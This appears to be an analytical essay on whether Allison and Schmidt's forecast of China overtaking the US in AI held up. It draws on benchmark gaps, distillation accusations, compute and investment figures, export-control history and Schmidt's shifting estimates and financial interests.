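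Two fair tests of Kimi K3 gave very different measures of the American lead. Most of the American models that outranked it in July were only weeks old, so Chow could write that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a large gap in hacking ability. The testers asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.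 The testers called these results preliminary, and hacking is only one skill.

Rankings also distort the comparison because they show how many models are ahead, but not by how much. K3 could therefore fall to ninth in the same month that the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence reached its record low, although that low was due to a different Chinese model.

The longest recent estimate is in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), a news analysis that Tom's Hardware published on 27 November. According to its headline, Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a warning about how large the gap could become, so it doesn't contradict measurements of four months. It is also close to the gap CAISI measured in April.

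### Unreleased models and distillation

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Laboratories in both countries use new models internally before they release them. If American companies hold theirs back for longer, the real gap is wider than the published one by the extra delay. Chinese companies that win users by publishing their models' weights have less reason to wait, but nobody outside the laboratories can check whether American companies do wait longer.

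Safety restrictions, by contrast, would leave an attacker with public access facing a smaller gap than the testers measured. In the July hacking tests, the American models ran with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes it harder to judge what the Chinese scores mean, because it costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder thought K3's poor hacking results supported the charge. Distillation could explain those results because American companies block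 many answers about hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would learn less about it. But there are other possible explanations, such as Moonshot training K3 less on hacking.

The accusers have an interest in tougher policy or weaker competitors. Even if they are right, distillation doesn't make a Chinese model less useful to the people who run it. It matters for the forecast because it works much better for keeping up with a leader than for passing one. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes "homegrown" capabilities, built with domestic compute, talent and data, from those obtained from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. It argues that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. By that standard, a four-month lag could overstate how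 close China is to leading on its own.

### Brain power and computing power

Some evidence supports Allison and Schmidt's view, in the Belfer Center paper, that "brain power matters more than computing power". Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, yet Grok 3 scored only two points higher than the updated V3 of March 2025. DeepSeek's engineering made up for much of the difference in hardware.

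Talent has not been enough for China to take the lead. Every model at the top of Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Better models have taken far more compute to train, and OpenAI used about 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Alibaba's Justin Lin said that American companies were putting "massive compute into next-gen research, whereas we are relatively stretched thin", Egypt Independent reported. Anthropic agrees that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and are held back by a lack of compute. Anthropic has a motive to say so, because it competes with those laboratories and wants tighter export controls, but Lin did not.

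The United States has far more AI computing power and private investment than China. A 2025 Epoch study of the biggest AI computing clusters found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China, though its sample covered only a fraction of the world's total. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The investment figures leave out much of the Chinese state's spending, as well as what big companies spend on their own projects. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings.

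China cannot easily close the gap with its own chips. Epoch calculates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity, the computing power it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But Chinese developers are learning to work with domestic hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, without any Nvidia chips.

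Talent and compute work together, so Allison and Schmidt were wrong to rank talent above compute. If they had been right about that, and about China's growing advantage in graduates, China should be ahead by now. Its shortage of compute is the most obvious reason it isn't.

### The forecast about research papers

Allison and Schmidt also used a forecast from the Allen Institute for AI that the United States would fall to second place in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025. The institute's researchers made this forecast by extending the trend in each country's share of papers. They used the same method to predict that China would lead in the most-cited half in 2019 and the most-cited 10% in 2020.

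It is too early for a firm answer on the top 1% of papers by citations, because papers from 2025 are still collecting citations. The nearest available evidence is the data on 2023 papers in Stanford's 2025 AI Index. China published the most AI papers that year, about 23% of the world's total, and received the most citations. But American institutions contributed to 50 of the 100 most-cited papers, down from 64 in 2021, while Chinese institutions contributed to 34.

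The top 1% would have been more than 2,400 papers in 2023, so China could already have been ahead in that group while still behind in the much smaller group of a hundred. The trend is in the direction the institute predicted, and the forecast may well turn out to be right, or only a few years early. Even so, it would be weak evidence of who has the best models, since the leading American companies now keep many of their most valuable methods out of the journals.

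## How did the authors' views change, and did the trajectory they assumed continue?

Since 2020, Schmidt's estimates of the gap between the United States and China have ranged from an American lead of up to three years to China "pulling ahead". Some of the changes followed new evidence, but his recent account of his earlier views doesn't match what he wrote at the time. The forecast also assumed that the "current trajectory" would continue, which it may not have done, because the United States acted against China's AI industry.

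### Before ChatGPT

Schmidt's best-known forecast dates from November 2017, when he was still executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet. He told a summit on AI and security that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The host's transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was summarising the strategy China had published that July, and he added that the Chinese government "said that". But Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented this as his own prediction, and a year later Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding quoted it as his warning in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*.

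When someone asked later in the session about the next five years, he gave his own forecast. He assumed that "our lead will continue over the next five years" and that China would catch up extremely quickly, so the two countries might be level by then. He found it hard to see how China could be ahead.

The 2019 and 2020 papers make a forecast very similar to the 2017 one, again giving America five years. This similarity makes it slightly more likely that Schmidt was Allison's anonymous collaborator in 2019. Two or three of the original five years had passed when these papers appeared, but Allison and Schmidt gave no reason for restarting the count. The original five years ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, with the United States still clearly ahead.

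In late August 2020, Schmidt told an online event that China was "on its way to surpass" the United States "in many, many ways", according to Global Government Forum's *Former Google chief* (2020). He expected China to end up with better research, wider uses of technology and "a stronger computing infrastructure". The prediction about computing has turned out the least accurate, because the United States now has much more AI computing power than China. Schmidt's warning, like the paper's, was conditional, describing what would happen "if we don't act now".

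That October he called for a national AI strategy based on "whatever it takes". Heath (2020) reported the speech in *Artificial Intelligence Cold War on the horizon* and wrote that the United States led "for now", but those were the reporter's words.

### From "an eternity" to "a nanosecond"

At a Harvard talk moderated by Allison in October 2023, Schmidt said that China had come to large language models too late. Martinez (2023), in *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI*, reported two of his reasons: a shortage of Chinese-language training data and unfamiliarity with open source. In Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), he also said that American chip restrictions had left China "having trouble keeping up". He said China was "a couple years behind" but still predicted that "they're going to win", without giving a date.

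His view of data had changed more than his view of the race. The 2020 paper called China the Saudi Arabia of data, but he now thought it was short of the data that mattered. He also told the students that "data is not your problem", because developers could generate what they needed, and that talent and algorithms were the real difficulty. He was talking about people who build open-source models, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the paper's confidence in China's data.

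In May 2024 Schmidt told Bloomberg that America was ahead of China by "two or three years", which he said was "an eternity" in his world (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). Epoch AI's index put China's lag that month at 14 months, its highest point but still well short of Schmidt's estimate.

Six months later, Schmidt had changed his mind. On 18 November 2024, again at Harvard with Allison moderating, he said that the United States was falling behind, according to The Harvard Crimson. He cited China's subsidies and electricity supply, and told Allison that his next book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area". In a Bloomberg interview about his own new book, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind. "I'm now wrong", he said, because Chinese companies had just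 released models, including Alibaba's Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones. He said China had "caught up" or was "very close behind".

This is the clearest case of Schmidt changing his view because of new evidence, and he deserves credit for admitting his mistake. But the evidence showed only that China was "close behind", not that the US was "falling behind". DeepSeek's V3, released a month later, still scored clearly below OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's index.

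Schmidt went further in May 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had shaken the stock market. He and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that China was "at parity or pulling ahead" in a variety of technologies, "notably at the A.I. frontier" (reproduced in *The Middle Kingdom Rising*, 2025). No Chinese model led at the time. By December he was writing that American laboratories still led the push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human cognition.

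The six-month figure comes from a talk Schmidt gave in Washington at an expo run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank he co-founded and funded. According to the transcript in Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he said that a year earlier he had thought China was "1 to 2 years behind", but that the latest analysis put it within six months, "a nanosecond" in his world. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) dates the talk to May 2026, which fits his remark that DeepSeek had released V4 a week before. He gave the same figure in a discussion with the economist Alan Blinder, according to the headline of ZN.UA's *Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року*, published on 1 July. He repeated it in San Francisco on 22 October 2026, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026).

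A year before the expo talk was May 2025, the month of the New York Times article, and China cannot have been both level at the frontier and one to two years behind it then. Schmidt may have been remembering his estimate from 2024, or he may have said different things to different audiences. In June 2025 he also described a rival six months behind, but that was a hypothetical country in a doomsday scenario (Fortune, 2025). His later account implies that China closed most of a large gap within a year. Epoch's measurements show a steadier lag of about four months in August 2025 and the same average for open-weight models in 2026. Six months is a reasonable estimate for 2026, between Epoch's figure and CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro.

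### Winning the frontier, losing the era

Since 2025 Schmidt has paid more attention to what the United States and China each do with AI. At Harvard that December, he said China was better at building AI into everyday products and cared less about superintelligence. The two countries therefore seemed to be "pursuing different paths", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He also said he saw "nothing but open-source leadership in China", two years after listing unfamiliarity with open source as a Chinese weakness.

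Schmidt (2025), in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, set out the argument more fully. China's official plan aims for 90% adoption in key sectors by 2030, and he cited a poll in which 60% of Chinese employees said they used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of Americans. America's greatest risk, he wrote, was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". This is close to the 2020 paper's position that China was strong in applications and America was ahead in invention, and is much clearer than the column's phrase "where it matters most". He no longer gave a date for China to take the overall lead.

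China may have had less choice about its path than this suggests. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes that path to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. A company that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to work on cheap models and practical uses.

Allison moderated the Harvard events in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At the 2024 event, he and Schmidt stressed that the race was intensifying, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). Harvard IOP's *Kissinger and the Future of AI ft. Eric Schmidt* announced that both men would draw on their published work with Henry Kissinger. The Crimson's reports of the three events include no comment from Allison on the five-year forecast, although the five years had ended by December 2025 on either way of counting.

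### What the United States did next

In August 2020 Schmidt said it was "always better to run faster" than to rely on bans and tariffs. But in March 2021 his commission's final report recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, along with more federal money for AI research and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By 2026 he was describing how hard he had worked, while on the commission, to get the first Trump administration and then Biden's to restrict chips.

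The Biden administration introduced its broad export controls in October 2022. It tightened them a year later, which stopped sales of the H800. Nvidia had designed that chip to stay within the first limits, and DeepSeek used it to train V3. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip made for China, but in July it agreed to let them resume. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

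These reversals reflected a dispute about what winning means. Transformer reports that Biden's officials increasingly feared China would reach AGI first, and saw limiting its access to chips as the way to prevent that. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wanted the world to run on American technology, and argued that it was better to have Chinese AI depend on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided", while Anthropic wanted them tighter.

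### Does a warning that works count as a miss?

Allison and Schmidt meant their forecast as a warning. If the warning led to the export controls, and those controls kept America ahead, it would be unfair to count the forecast as a plain failure.

There is good evidence that Schmidt influenced policy. Transformer links his commission to the controls, partly through people such as Jason Matheny, who worked on the commission and then in the White House. But Congress had created the commission before either version of the paper came out, and other groups were pushing for similar measures, so the paper may have made little difference.

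It is harder to show that the controls kept America ahead. They came only a month before ChatGPT, too late to explain why Chinese companies had no rival ready. They better explain why China hasn't closed the remaining gap, since Chinese developers complain about a shortage of compute. In September 2025 Schmidt also said the restrictions had slowed China's work towards AGI, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025).

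Schmidt has been inconsistent about how long the hardware restrictions on China worked. In November 2024 he said that restricting hardware "worked for a while" and, according to The Harvard Crimson, that Chinese firms had since matched American hardware. In May 2026 he said the policy had worked but was "largely beginning to not work", because Chinese engineers were using software to get good results from Huawei's slower Ascend chips. The later account is more believable, since Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia.

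The argument that the forecast would have come true without export controls contradicts the paper's premise that "brain power" matters more than computing power, because the controls limit China's compute but not its number of engineers.

Private investment is a further problem for the defence, because it was under way before the warning. Schmidt told CNAS in 2017 that the private sector was paying for the boom in AI, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in the same summer as the paper. In 2020 the White House planned to raise spending on non-military AI research to $2 billion a year by 2022, while Microsoft alone has since put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies had strong commercial reasons to build large models whether or not anyone in Washington was worried about China.

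The assumed trajectory was also doubtful from the start. The paper's "era of implementation" closely resembles the "age of implementation" in Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, which Allison and Schmidt cited. In a 2018 review of that book, Zwetsloot and colleagues argued that deep learning had advanced through a series of smaller innovations that were still continuing. They expected basic research laboratories to keep making advances that product-focused companies could not, and over the next few years that largely happened. Those advances explain America's lead after ChatGPT better than any response to the warning does, so the forecast went wrong partly because Allison and Schmidt misjudged where AI was heading.

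### Schmidt's interest in the race

Critics have questioned Schmidt's motives since the warning came out. In *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, published that September, Vanian (2020) pointed to Schmidt's investments in AI startups and his huge holding in Alphabet. Vanian wrote that Schmidt and some politicians appeared to be "stoking fears" of China to win more government money for AI. Schmidt was also still chairing the commission at the time.

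Schmidt's financial interest has grown since then. After describing the use of AI in drones in Ukraine, he told the SCSP audience that he had a company there and had started a data-centre business. An October 2026 Fortune headline referred to his "$20 billion Anthropic windfall". He therefore stands to gain from some policies that fear of China encourages, including the tighter export controls that Anthropic wants.

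Schmidt's interests don't make his claims false. Transformer, which is critical of the race story, also argues that its premise needs checking whatever its supporters' motives. It notes that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute. This is evidence against a Chinese sprint towards AGI, but it fits quite well with the 2020 paper's emphasis on applying AI. Schmidt's interests also don't explain everything he says. Someone who only wanted to spread alarm would be unlikely to have told Bloomberg in 2024 that America was years ahead, or to have said, as China Daily reported in 2026, that China was not America's enemy.

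His interests matter more when he gives no evidence that others can check. For example, he didn't identify the "most recent analysis" behind his six-month estimate, so the estimate deserves less weight than the published measurements, even though it roughly agrees with them.
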